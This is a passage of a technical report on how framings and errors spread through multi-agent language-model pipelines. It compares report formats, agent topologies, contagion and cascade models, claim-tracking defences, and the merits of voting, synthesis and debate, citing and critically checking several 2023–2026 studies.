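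Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that asking an agent which of two approaches looked more promising could lead it to pick one and drop the qualifications. They give examples rather than a count, but the examples suggest that a framing in the brief can affect how certain the report sounds as well as what it covers.

The choice of model also matters. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) found that a weaker subagent's summary often omits the signs that a document is doubtful.

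### A format for reports

A report format can give each of these fragile items its own field. The subagent that had the payment records filled in the five-field report below.

> The number of new paying customers was 600 in both February and March. I counted first payments in the full payment records for both months, and I have high confidence in those counts. The brief assumes that sign-ups fell, but payments do not show a fall. The website counter on the dashboard shows 3,000 sign-ups in February and 2,000 in March. Either the counter missed some sign-ups, or fewer people signed up without paying. I have low confidence in any explanation because I have not checked whether the counter worked in March or whether the number of free accounts changed. We should say only that the recorded number fell, without giving a cause, until somebody has compared the counter with the list of new accounts,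 which the engineers who run the website can supply.

The finding is a count rather than a percentage, so the orchestrator can compare it with other figures. The evidence field separates what the subagent counted from what it copied. The confidence field has two entries because one rating would hide the difference between a solid count and a weak explanation. "Not checked" also covers sources the subagent couldn't open, such as the blocked web pages that subagents failed to mention in an earlier example.

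The last field contains all four parts of a blocking condition: what to stop, what has to happen first, who can help, and what to do meanwhile. It also leaves open the possibility that sign-ups really did fall, since steady payments are a reason to check the counter but don't prove that it broke.

None of these studies tests the five fields together, and tests of similar formats give little reason to expect headings alone to help much. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a programming agent at 181 points and had another agent take over. The second agent received the code either alone or with the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, or notes under fixed headings. The headings included evidence from tests and remaining uncertainty.

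| Second agent | Code only | Full log | Free-form summary | Fixed headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

The figures show the share of tasks solved. Notes with fixed headings and notes written as free-form summaries gave nearly the same results, and the full log gave the best results with all three models. But the second agent's starting prompt was typically nearly nine times as long with the log as with either kind of notes. An orchestrator can't read five full logs for every question, but it should be able to open one when a report looks odd.

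*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) found a more limited benefit. Structured notes made agents 10 percentage points better at reporting which actions they had completed, but many of their detailed test reports were still incomplete.

The evidence for the individual fields is uneven:

- **Finding.** None of the studies tests whether asking for raw figures before an explanation keeps them in the report.
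- **Evidence and confidence.** The closest test is the one by Singha Roy and colleagues, in which instructions to match claims to evidence worked much better when the agent also had the full documents. They didn't test separate fields.
- **Not checked.** Liu asked for something similar, namely which rules the writer had verified and what it couldn't explain. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.49 with this request and 3.83 without it.
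- **Contradicts the brief.** The repair experiment supports stating what to stop and what to do instead. However, the researchers wrote those statements themselves, so it doesn't show that a subagent would notice the contradiction.

The stronger argument for fixed fields is that ordinary code can find and copy them. In the experiment by Sun, Wang and colleagues, the condition survived in all 336 episodes in which the handoff carried it forward directly. The pipeline can do the same with the last field by passing it word for word to the agent that writes the final answer, instead of relying on the orchestrator to summarize it. Following a claim through many agents takes more elaborate records.

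The code can also keep the run from finishing while that field contains an unanswered objection. In the sign-ups case, it would hold back the answer about pricing until the orchestrator had arranged for someone to compare the counter with the list of new accounts.

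## Choosing which agents read which outputs

A report can bias another subagent just by reaching it too early. In the sign-ups case, if the subagent with the payment records reads four reports that give pricing as the cause before it writes its own, it may explain away its steady payment counts. If it writes first, the orchestrator gets the counts regardless of what the other four subagents conclude.

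A pipeline's topology is the pattern of which agents read which other agents' outputs. In a star, the orchestrator exchanges text with every subagent, and the subagents don't read each other's outputs. In a chain, each agent reads what came before it. In a mesh, every agent reads every other agent's output. Orchestrated pipelines are usually designed as stars, but how they work depends on which text ends up in each agent's context. If the subagents also read a shared notes file, the pipeline works more like a mesh.

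### Informational cascades

The economics paper *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how a line of sensible people can settle on a wrong answer. In its model, people choose one after another between two options. Each person has a private clue that is right more often than not, and sees what the earlier people chose but not their clues. An informational cascade starts when a person's best choice is to copy the others regardless of their own clue.

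Suppose the subagents in the sign-ups case reason like these people. They take turns answering "pricing" or "counter", and each one's records point to the true cause 70% of the time. The counter is broken, but the first two subagents happen to have misleading records.

1. The first subagent says "pricing", because its own records are all it has.
2. The second subagent's records agree, so it says "pricing" too. If they had disagreed, the evidence would have been balanced and it would have tossed a coin.
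3. The third subagent finds the steady payments, which point to the counter. This clue cancels out the first report. The second report still counts a little towards pricing, though a coin toss could have produced it. The odds are 0.85 to 0.65, or about 1.3 to 1, so the third subagent says "pricing".
4. The fourth subagent knows that the third would have said "pricing" whatever its records showed, so it learns nothing from that answer. It is in the same position as the third and makes the same choice, as does everyone after it.

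The formulas in Bikhchandani and colleagues imply that a long line of subagents ends in the wrong cascade 25% of the time if each subagent's clue is right 70% of the time. A single subagent would be wrong 30% of the time, so the rest of the line adds very little. A majority vote among five subagents that couldn't see each other's answers would be wrong 16% of the time, and a larger vote would be wrong less often.

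The outcome changes if people can see the earlier clues as well as the choices. A wrong run can still start, but everyone sees each new clue, and enough opposing clues will eventually reverse the run. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) independently reached a similar result, in which people do what others are doing instead of using their own information, and the group ends up worse off.

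Unlike the people in this theory, subagents can give figures and reasons in their reports, so a later agent may see the payment counts as well as the verdict. That should make a run of wrong verdicts easier to stop, as long as the figures stay in the report.

In other ways, subagents are probably worse placed. The theory assumes the clues have independent errors, which isn't true of subagents that share a model and a brief. It also assumes everybody weighs the earlier choices correctly, so the hundredth person in a cascade is no more confident than the third, because they know everyone in between was copying. A language model may count a hundred matching reports as a hundred pieces of evidence. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, answers flipped more than twice as often with just a statement that three agents agreed.

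### A model of how a claim spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model of contagion to follow a single false claim through a team of agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or reaches a conclusion that would fail without it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it doesn't count. Because the definition includes unstated reliance on a claim, the model is closer to framing than most work on errors is. A brief can rely on "pricing caused the fall" without saying so.

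The model gives each agent *i* a probability *sᵢ(t)* of having adopted the claim by round *t*. Two numbers control how that probability changes:

- β (transmission) is the chance that one agent that has adopted the claim gets a given reader to adopt it in one round.
- δ (recovery) is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round.

If an agent reads several others, each of them has a separate chance to persuade it. The chance that none succeeds is the product of their chances of failing, which gives the update rule:

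*sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · sⱼ(t))]*

The product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The first term is the chance that agent *i* already had the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it didn't have the claim and picked it up.

While the claim is still rare, the product is close to a simple sum, and the claim spreads if

*β · ρ(A) > δ*

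Here *A* is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the links feed back into each other. If every agent starts with a positive number and repeatedly replaces it with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads, ρ(A) is the average factor by which the numbers grow per step in the long run.

For an orchestrator linked both ways to four subagents, ρ is 2, the square root of the number of subagents. If β = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, then βρ is 0.6, three times δ, so the claim spreads. If the orchestrator starts with a 2% chance of having adopted the claim and each subagent with a 1% chance, then after one round the orchestrator's chance is about 0.8 × 2% + 0.3 × (4 × 1%) = 2.8%, and each subagent's is about 0.8 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% = 1.4%. Both have grown by a factor of 1.4. To stop the growth, the builder would have to lower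 β below 0.1 or raise δ above 0.6.

Extra links matter more as the team grows. With ten subagents, ρ is about 3.2 in a star, but 10 if all eleven agents read one another's outputs.

In a strictly one-way chain, text never returns to an agent it has already passed, so ρ is 0. The condition then can't hold, however easily the agents persuade each other, because it tests whether an error feeds on itself through a loop. An error in the first agent can still reach every other agent without a loop. With β = 0.92 and a single pass, an error in the first of five agents has a 72% chance (0.92⁴) of reaching the last one.

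This is a gap in how Xie and colleagues use the condition. They offer it as the mechanism by which errors spread in general, and two of the six agent frameworks they tested are one-way chains, but they checked it directly only on a star and a mesh.

### Fitting the model

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by tracking a meaningless codeword through teams of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials per layout. The layouts determine the values of ρ in the table.

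| Layout | ρ | β | δ | Share of agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | Depends on the links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The chain reached 92% even though its ρ is 0.

The fitted curves follow the data closely, but the parameters are hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues treat β as a measure of how susceptible the agents are and use *A* to represent the effect of the layout. If this separation worked, β would be similar in every layout, but it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92. The fit also assumes that all five agents start at the same average level, although only one has the codeword at first, so the chain's β doesn't isolate transmission across a single link.

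Recovery was close to zero in every layout, perhaps because an agent has no reason to doubt a codeword. With δ near zero, almost any layout that contains a loop meets the condition, so the condition is little help in judging which design is safer. Xie and colleagues describe their risk indicator as a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

The model also leaves out disagreement. It counts only the agents that have adopted the claim, so its prediction for a reader with three reports blaming pricing is the same whether a fourth report contradicts them or doesn't exist. Kumarappan and Mujoo's results suggest that one dissenter can make a large difference, but a builder choosing a topology with this model would see no benefit in passing a dissenting report to the reader.

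Xie and colleagues tracked how a plausible error, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, spread through teams of three or four agents. All the agents ended up using the notice in five of the six frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth. The error spread even though several of the teams included a reviewer.

They also argue that late corrections are harder, a tendency they call consensus inertia. Their evidence is that a team had produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated output when somebody intervened at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when somebody intervened at step 6. The difference mostly reflects the extra time before the intervention. It doesn't measure whether the later correction was less likely to work, though more contaminated text does mean more to find and fix.

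### Tracking claims and sending them back

Xie and colleagues then built a software layer that sits between the agents. It is designed to lower β and raise δ without changing the topology.

The layer splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has confirmed. If a claim follows from the record, the layer passes it on. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer starts a rollback step, which blocks the message and returns it to the agent that wrote it with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a set number of failed rewrites, the layer drops the claim and passes on the rest of the message.

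Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The mode that takes the least work passes these claims on, tagged as unverified. A middle mode looks for evidence only when such a claim comes from a central agent, such as one that combines other agents' work. The strictest mode looks for evidence for every such claim.

The table compares these modes with asking each agent to review its own message before sending it. The last column gives the average number of tokens per usable answer without the error.

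| Method | Final answers without the error | Usable answers without the error | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Tag unverified claims | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Check those from central agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Check all of them | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Checking everything cost nearly twice as much as checking only the central agents and gained one or two points. A method can also keep an error out of the final answer by making the answer unusable. One existing defence blocks whole messages, and another blocks unexpected routes between agents. Both kept the error out of more than three-quarters of final answers, but only 11% and 16% of their answers, respectively, were both usable and free of the error.

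The layer did worst on LangGraph, the only one of the three frameworks tested that had a star topology. Between 58% and 96% of LangGraph's final answers were free of the error, depending on the mode and how the error was worded.

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the strict version to see which mattered. The version that didn't split messages into claims kept the error out of 40% of final answers, though this varied enormously between runs. The version without detection kept it out of 14.4%. The version that could detect errors but couldn't block messages or send them back kept it out of 3.1%, hardly better than the 2.2% with no layer, and used nearly five times as many tokens as the unprotected team. An orchestrator that receives both a claim and a warning about it can easily go on using the claim.

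In these results, the layer could find evidence that contradicted the false claim. A framing is harder to check, since the layer might never extract a question's premise as a claim. If it did, it would at least tag "pricing caused the fall" as unverified, and ordinary code could attach that tag to every copy, which most pipelines don't do.

Rollback could also protect a framing from correction. Suppose the layer confirms "sign-ups fell in March" because the dashboard shows a fall, and the subagent with the payment records then reports that sign-ups may not have fallen. Because this conflicts with the confirmed claim, the rules above could lead the layer to block the one useful report and ask the subagent to rewrite it. A safer rule would treat the conflict as a reason to reopen the confirmed claim.

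### Chains, roles and a reviewer that helped for a time

A framing shifts how likely an answer seems, so experiments that track agents' probabilities are in some ways more relevant than ones that track a codeword. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, gave agents 70 scenarios, each with three people in the same situation who differed in age, gender and race. One asked which of three patients should get a kidney. Each agent divided a probability of 1 among the three people and gave reasons, and later agents read those reasons.

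Li and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how uneven the probabilities were. It is 0 when all three probabilities are equal and higher when one person gets most of the probability. In a chain of four identical agents, the average coefficient rose by 22% to 65% from the first agent to the last for seven of eight models, and fell by a fifth for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Giving the agents different roles didn't prevent the rise. A doctor, an engineer, a lawyer and a merchant produced much the same pattern as four identical agents. Another chain had a judge, an analyst, a "reflector" that evaluated the earlier analyses, and a summarizer. The reflector's probabilities were more even than the analyst's for six of the eight models. The summarizer's were less even than the reflector's for all eight, and for five of those six models they were also less even than the analyst's. With DeepSeek-V3,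 for example, unevenness was 0.147 for the analyst, 0.091 for the reflector and 0.148 for the summarizer.

The summarizer may have undone the reflector's work because it was told to integrate all the earlier views, of which the reflector's was only one. If so, a reviewer in the middle of a chain needs to be able to change what later agents read, much as detection had to be paired with rollback in the experiments by Xie and colleagues.

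The more elaborate layouts didn't help either. The table shows the average Gini coefficient of the first and last agents.

| Layout | Agents | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of identical agents | 4 | 0.133 to 0.186 | 0.077 to 0.109 |
| Parallel | 6 | 0.128 to 0.191 | 0.074 to 0.146 |
| Fully connected | 6 | 0.121 to 0.184 | 0.065 to 0.140 |
| Spindle | 7 | 0.122 to 0.235 | 0.067 to 0.155 |

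These layouts differ in roles and number of agents as well as links, so the table can't isolate the effect of topology. The best comparison is between the parallel and fully connected layouts, which use the same six roles, and the difference in their results is small.

The spindle layout is more informative because it has a bottleneck. A judge passes its reasons to two experts, a summarizer combines all three views, two more experts read the summary, and a second summarizer finishes. For all seven models with usable figures, the first summarizer was more lopsided than the judge and both experts. The figures for the eighth, DeepSeek-R1, repeat two of DeepSeek-V3's values, which looks like a copying error. An orchestrator that combines reports and then briefs a second batch of subagents is in the same position as the first summarizer.

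When repeated fully connected teams mixed GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, the Gini coefficient ended at 1.44 times its starting value, compared with 2.04 times for GPT-4o mini alone and 1.20 times for DeepSeek-R1 alone.

Li and colleagues also found that the rise was larger when agents read the views of everyone before them than when they read only the previous agent's view. Liu's agents, by contrast, did better with the full record than with a summary, but that record contained observations from a game, while the history in Li's study contained opinions about the same three people. The same distinction appears in the economists' theory, where a group can get stuck on a wrong answer if its members see only earlier choices, but can recover if they see earlier clues.

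### A true sentence that tilted every agent

One example in this study comes closest to framing. Three salespeople aged 40, 60 and 90 apply for a work visa with otherwise identical qualifications. One Gemini model gave them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Li and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt: "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society."

The first agent in the chain now gave the youngest applicant 0.6 and the oldest 0.1. The other three all gave 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. None of them objected that the applicants were salespeople and that innovation therefore had little to do with the job.

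Li and colleagues call the sentence neutral. It contains nothing false about any applicant, but it makes age look relevant, so it is a framing in this report's sense. Most of the shift happened in the first agent. The later agents added a little to it and then repeated it, so the chain's main failure was that no agent challenged the sentence.

The example covers one scenario, and the prompt pushed the agents in that direction with instructions to consider the added information and to take account of "age, race, gender, etc." In its reasons, the first agent said that it was following these instructions and that a real visa decision could not lawfully depend on age.

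The same instruction to weigh demographic factors appears throughout the study, so the results don't show how much prejudice would emerge unprompted. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

A rising Gini coefficient can reflect growing bias or growing confidence in a correct answer, because it measures only how strongly an agent favours somebody. In the kidney example, the first agent gave a 50-year-old patient 0.8, ahead of patients aged 80 and 90, and the last agent gave the same patient 0.9. Many doctors would also favour the younger patient, but the increase should still worry a builder because no agent had brought any new evidence.

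The paper's definition of the measure also contains a mistake. The formula divides by one less than the number of options, but the worked example divides by the number of options. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.400 and the example gives 0.267. This doesn't affect the percentage increases above as long as the tables use one version throughout.

### Errors that shrink as they travel

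Errors don't always grow along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), chains of two or three models wrote about general topics such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each model read the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

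Jamshidi and colleagues also matched individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% as unsupported as before and made 7% worse. It "overcorrected" another 4%, meaning it damaged or removed something true. It deleted 11%, so some of the improvement came from removing claims rather than correcting them.

The order of the models is a serious confound. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for the first position, and Llama 3 70B's exactly matches the average for the last position in the three-model chains. GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama always went last, so much of the fall could be a difference between models. A separate test of different orders partly supports this. Chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. But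 GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first, so reading earlier answers probably did help it.

The difference in topic may explain why these errors shrank while the outdated notice in the study by Xie and colleagues spread. A model that reads a mistake about photosynthesis can compare it with what it learned in training, but its training won't have covered when a particular company moved its data or how many people signed up in March. A reader can correct an error only if it has another source of information, and the orchestrator has none for most of what a subagent reports.

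### A few agents that never change their minds

In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) studied a much larger mesh, in which fifty copies of a small Llama model discussed a policy for ten rounds, each reading the positions and reasons of all the others. Positions ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Most agents started between −1 and +1 and could move one step per round. Up to ten agents stayed at +2 throughout.

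The table shows how far the other agents moved on average.

| Topic | No fixed agents | Two fixed agents | Ten fixed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.89 |
| Immigration limits | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.91 |
| Climate action | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.92 |

On AI safety regulation, a fixed minority of one in five agents pulled the rest most of the way to its position. On the other three topics, the agents drifted towards agreement even without fixed agents, so the model seems to have already leaned towards one side. Berjawi and colleagues always placed the fixed agents on the side the model already favoured and didn't test the opposite side. They also used only one layout, so the study can't show whether fewer links would have slowed the drift.

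The agents also came to give reasons similar to the fixed minority's, even where their own stated positions had moved only moderately. If subagents read each other's outputs, their reports may therefore sound more alike than their conclusions are.

A subagent with a slanted brief can act like one of these fixed agents. If it is told to find which part of the pricing was at fault, it will keep arguing from the premise that some part was, however often the other agents reply, because its brief hasn't changed.

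### The two roles of an orchestrator

Results about central agents seem to conflict. An orchestrator can catch subagents' mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found fewer logical contradictions with an orchestrator than at baseline. But in CrewAI and LangGraph, the two star-shaped frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, an error that began with the central agent reached every agent on the team.

Both can be true because the outcome depends on where the error starts. When the error began with a worker in the same two frameworks, the rates were only 15.9% and 9.7%. A worker's error can reach other workers only through the central agent, which can compare it with the other workers' reports. An error by the central agent goes straight to every worker, usually as an instruction, and no worker has enough information to challenge it.

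An orchestrator's errors can spread much more widely than a subagent's. Suppose an orchestrator with four subagents accepts a subagent's error 10% of the time, and each subagent accepts the orchestrator's error 60% of the time. An error that starts in one subagent then has a 6% chance (0.1 × 0.6) of reaching any given one of the others through the orchestrator. An error that starts in the orchestrator reaches an average of 2.4 subagents. Halving the orchestrator's acceptance rate to 5% would cut the 6% chance to 3%, but the orchestrator's own errors would still reach 2.4 subagents on average.

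The low rates for workers may overstate how well the central agents filtered. Each team had four agents, so one worker that adopted the error would make up 25% of the team. Rates of 9.7% and 15.9% suggest either that the measure didn't count that worker or that the worker often didn't use the error, in which case the central agent had nothing to filter.

The greater concern with framings is that the orchestrator spreads them. Comparing the subagents' reports rarely exposes a premise they all took from the orchestrator's briefs, so catching it takes a reader who hasn't adopted it.

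### Which links to allow

No study here followed a framing through an orchestrated pipeline while varying only who read what, so the following choices rest on related evidence.

In the first round, a subagent should read only its brief, the user's words and its own sources, so that one subagent's early guess doesn't become the starting point for the rest. The orchestrator still has to compare the reports afterwards, because separate agents whose answers were never compared did badly in experiments by Kim and colleagues. An exception is work that depends on another subagent's output, such as testing code that another subagent has written. The tester needs the code, but not the coding subagent's opinion that it is correct.

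A second round of briefs needs more care because it turns the pipeline into a loop. An orchestrator that sends out one batch of briefs and then answers the user can spread its framing only once. If it reads the reports and writes new briefs, it can use its first conclusion as a premise in those briefs, then treat the new reports as further support for that conclusion.

The orchestrator can limit the spread of framings by passing on observations without verdicts. The experiment with different amounts of history and the theory of cascades both suggest this would help, though neither includes a test in a pipeline. Choosing which observations to send is itself a framing, but a subagent can at least disagree with what they seem to imply.

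If a pipeline can check only some messages, it should check the orchestrator's briefs and summaries first. Xie and colleagues got most of the benefit of checking everything by checking only uncertain claims from central agents. Builders should also look at the logs of what each agent received, because shared memory, copied conversation histories and automatic summaries create links that a diagram of the pipeline doesn't show.

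In the sign-ups case, suppose the orchestrator has its five reports and is briefing another subagent to look through recent changes to the website's code. The brief should include the counter's totals for February and March, the 600 first payments in each month and the date of the price change. It should not mention that four of the five reports give pricing as the cause.

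## Combining the reports by vote, synthesis or debate

The pipeline has to turn the subagents' reports into one answer. It can take the most common answer (a vote) or have one agent, usually the orchestrator, write an answer from all the reports (synthesis). It can also let the subagents read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds (debate), which still ends in a vote or a synthesis.

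In the sign-ups case, the orchestrator asked all five subagents which part of the new pricing drove customers away. To undo that framing, a method of combining their reports has to reach an answer that the question left out.

### What a vote corrects

In 1907, Francis Galton reported that nearly 800 people at a livestock show had guessed the weight of an ox. Most guesses were poor, but the median was very close to the true weight. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, use this story to explain that voting works because independent errors cancel out.

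Subagents make errors of this kind too. If one misreads a date and another adds up a column wrongly, the other three can outvote them. The right answer doesn't even need a majority, only more votes than any other answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a large enough group of independent agents will almost always pick the right answer if each agent is slightly more likely to give it than any other. Their guarantee applies when

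*N > K/Δ²*

where *N* is the number of agents, *K* is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the next one. With three possible answers and a lead of 10 percentage points, it takes more than 300 agents. The formula is cautious, and much smaller groups benefit too, including the five subagents in the earlier shared-brief example.

As in that example, extra subagents make a wrong answer more certain if they share a slanted brief. In the sign-ups case, the counterevidence may not even be an option in the vote. Suppose two subagents blame annual billing, one blames the headline price, one blames the end of the free plan, and the fifth reports steady payments without naming a cause. Annual billing wins with two votes out of five, and the report of steady payments has no effect on the result.

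### From the society of mind to debate

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky described a mind as made up of many simple agents, none of them intelligent on its own. The book inspired *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), in which several copies of a language model work on the same question.

Each copy first answers alone. The program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's context and asks for an updated answer, and it can repeat this step for several rounds. Most of the experiments used three copies of the model behind ChatGPT and two rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, or of correct facts for the biographies.

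| Task | One agent | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School mathematics | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions | 63.9 | Not tested | 71.1 |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | Not tested | 73.8 |

Debate clearly beat voting on arithmetic, but on school mathematics the gap was four points, about the margin of error on each score. Du and colleagues also found cases in which every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which is impossible with a vote. In those cases, though, the question itself was sound, so the copies could check each other's working against it.

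Also in 2023, Zhuge and colleagues built larger "societies of mind" with up to 129 members. The members were language models and other neural networks, such as ones that interpret images, and they sent each other questions in ordinary language.

Researchers have since tried many variants of debate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey, sorts them by who takes part, how they interact and how they settle on an answer. A builder can change all three without correcting a slant in the question the agents debate.

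### Later tests of debate

The early gains proved hard to repeat. Smit and colleagues (2024) found that, without careful tuning, debate didn't reliably beat simpler methods such as sampling several independent answers. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five debate designs on nine benchmarks and found that they didn't consistently beat single-agent methods, even with more computation.

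*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) calls for better evaluation and for teams that mix different models. One prompt it reproduces makes an agent a critic whose job is "to question others judgement". The critic gets the same question as the other agents and has no instruction to doubt that question.

Debate can also make answers worse. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Accuracy was lower after debate in 21 of 30 combinations of group and task, including all ten groups on common-sense questions. It fell from 58.2% to 50.2% for two Llamas and a Mistral on those questions, and from 40.0% to 28.0% for one Llama and two Mistrals on exam questions.

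Many of the other changes were small enough to be due to chance, and some groups improved. A group with one of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on the exam questions. But Wynn and colleagues found that agents often switched from right answers to wrong ones after reading each other's reasoning. The prompt's instruction to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" may have encouraged this.

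Choi and colleagues separated the effect of having several agents from the effect of letting them communicate. They tested five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, everyone reads everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, everyone reads everyone | 70.5% | 67.6% |
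| Two rounds, fewer links | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds, a central agent combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting had the best average for both models, but its lead with Qwen comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of full debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, the two methods tied at about 73%. With Llama, voting still led by more than two points when arithmetic was excluded.

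The central agent, which combines other agents' answers as an orchestrator does, did worst. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 43% on arithmetic after two rounds. That model is a weak orchestrator by 2026 standards, but the 32-billion-parameter version also did worse on school mathematics with a central agent (80%) than with a vote (94%).

Newer models can debate without changing their minds. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents, including GPT-5.6 models, debate 50 opinion questions. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% for agents told to be hostile. In every set-up, though, agents' final choices matched their first in at least 92% of comparisons. A transcript full of disagreement is therefore poor evidence that the agents reconsidered anything, although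 keeping an opinion wasn't a mistake here because the questions had no right answers.

### Why talk alone doesn't raise expected accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple mathematical model. Each agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

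Let *w* be an agent's weight on the right answer and *W* its total weight. Its belief in the right answer is then *p* = *w*/*W*. If all *n* agents start with the same weights and read everyone's answers, they keep the same weights as each other throughout. Each gives the right answer with probability *p*, so on average *np* of them do. An agent's expected belief after the round is therefore

*(w + np)/(W + n) = (pW + np)/(W + n) = p*

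A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. Suppose each of five agents puts 2 of its 10 units of weight on the broken counter. On average, one agent says "counter", and the belief becomes (2 + 1)/(10 + 5), which is still 0.2. In a lucky round three agents might say "counter" and raise it to 0.33, but unlucky rounds lower it, so the average stays at 0.2.

Debate can still change the result of a vote, because the chance results of the first round now affect all the agents. With the weights above, the counter wins 5.8% of votes held before any debate and 6.8% of those held after one round, so debate hardly helps when the agents have been misled and the counter is right. If the agents instead put 8 of the 10 units on the right answer, one round slightly lowers the vote's accuracy, from 94.2% to 93.2%.

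The result depends on strong assumptions. Agents in the model only count answers, so the quality of an argument makes no difference, and no agent introduces new facts. The proof also assumes that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read each other, but it can fail when some agents have more links than others or when agents start with different beliefs. The average accuracy of real agents stayed roughly flat over the rounds, as the model predicts. Du's arithmetic results fit the model less well, perhaps because an agent that finds a mistake in a calculation does more than count answers.

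To improve on the martingale, a debate has to make right answers last longer or persuade more than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first tried this with a program that locked in an agent's answer once it was right. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average from 71% to 83%, but the method requires knowing the right answer in advance.

They then used the majority answer as a proxy for the correct one. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority. In another, an agent copied the majority 30% of the time. Both raised the two-round average from 73% to 76%, just below the 77% from a plain vote. Both would also strengthen the effect of a slanted brief, because they favor the majority answer even when the brief is what made it popular.

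### Echo chambers

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, reach a more pessimistic result by treating a debate as inference about "latent concepts", the ideas that an agent infers a question is about. In their model, the weight an agent gives each concept is how well the concept fits the question, multiplied by how well it fits each answer the agent has read.

Suppose the question alone favours the counter by 10 to 1, but each answer an agent reads is twice as likely under "pricing". Five such answers favour pricing by 2⁵, or 32 to 1, so pricing ends up ahead by 3.2 to 1, even if all five answers came from the same brief.

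Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes their leading concept approaches zero. If enough answers share a concept, they outweigh both the other answers and the question. When several agents share a misconception, each additional agent that has it lowers the debate's expected accuracy. The proofs assume that the question and the other answers affect an agent's reply only through the concept it infers, which is a large simplification.

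One of their remedies is to pass on only the answers that differ most from each other. They prove that this makes a group less likely to settle on a misconception that at least half its members share. In the sign-ups case, this remedy would drop some of the near-identical pricing reports and probably keep the one about payments.

Another remedy is to keep the answers most similar to the question. This is sensible when the question is sound, but if the question wrongly assumes that the problem is pricing, this method favours reports about pricing.

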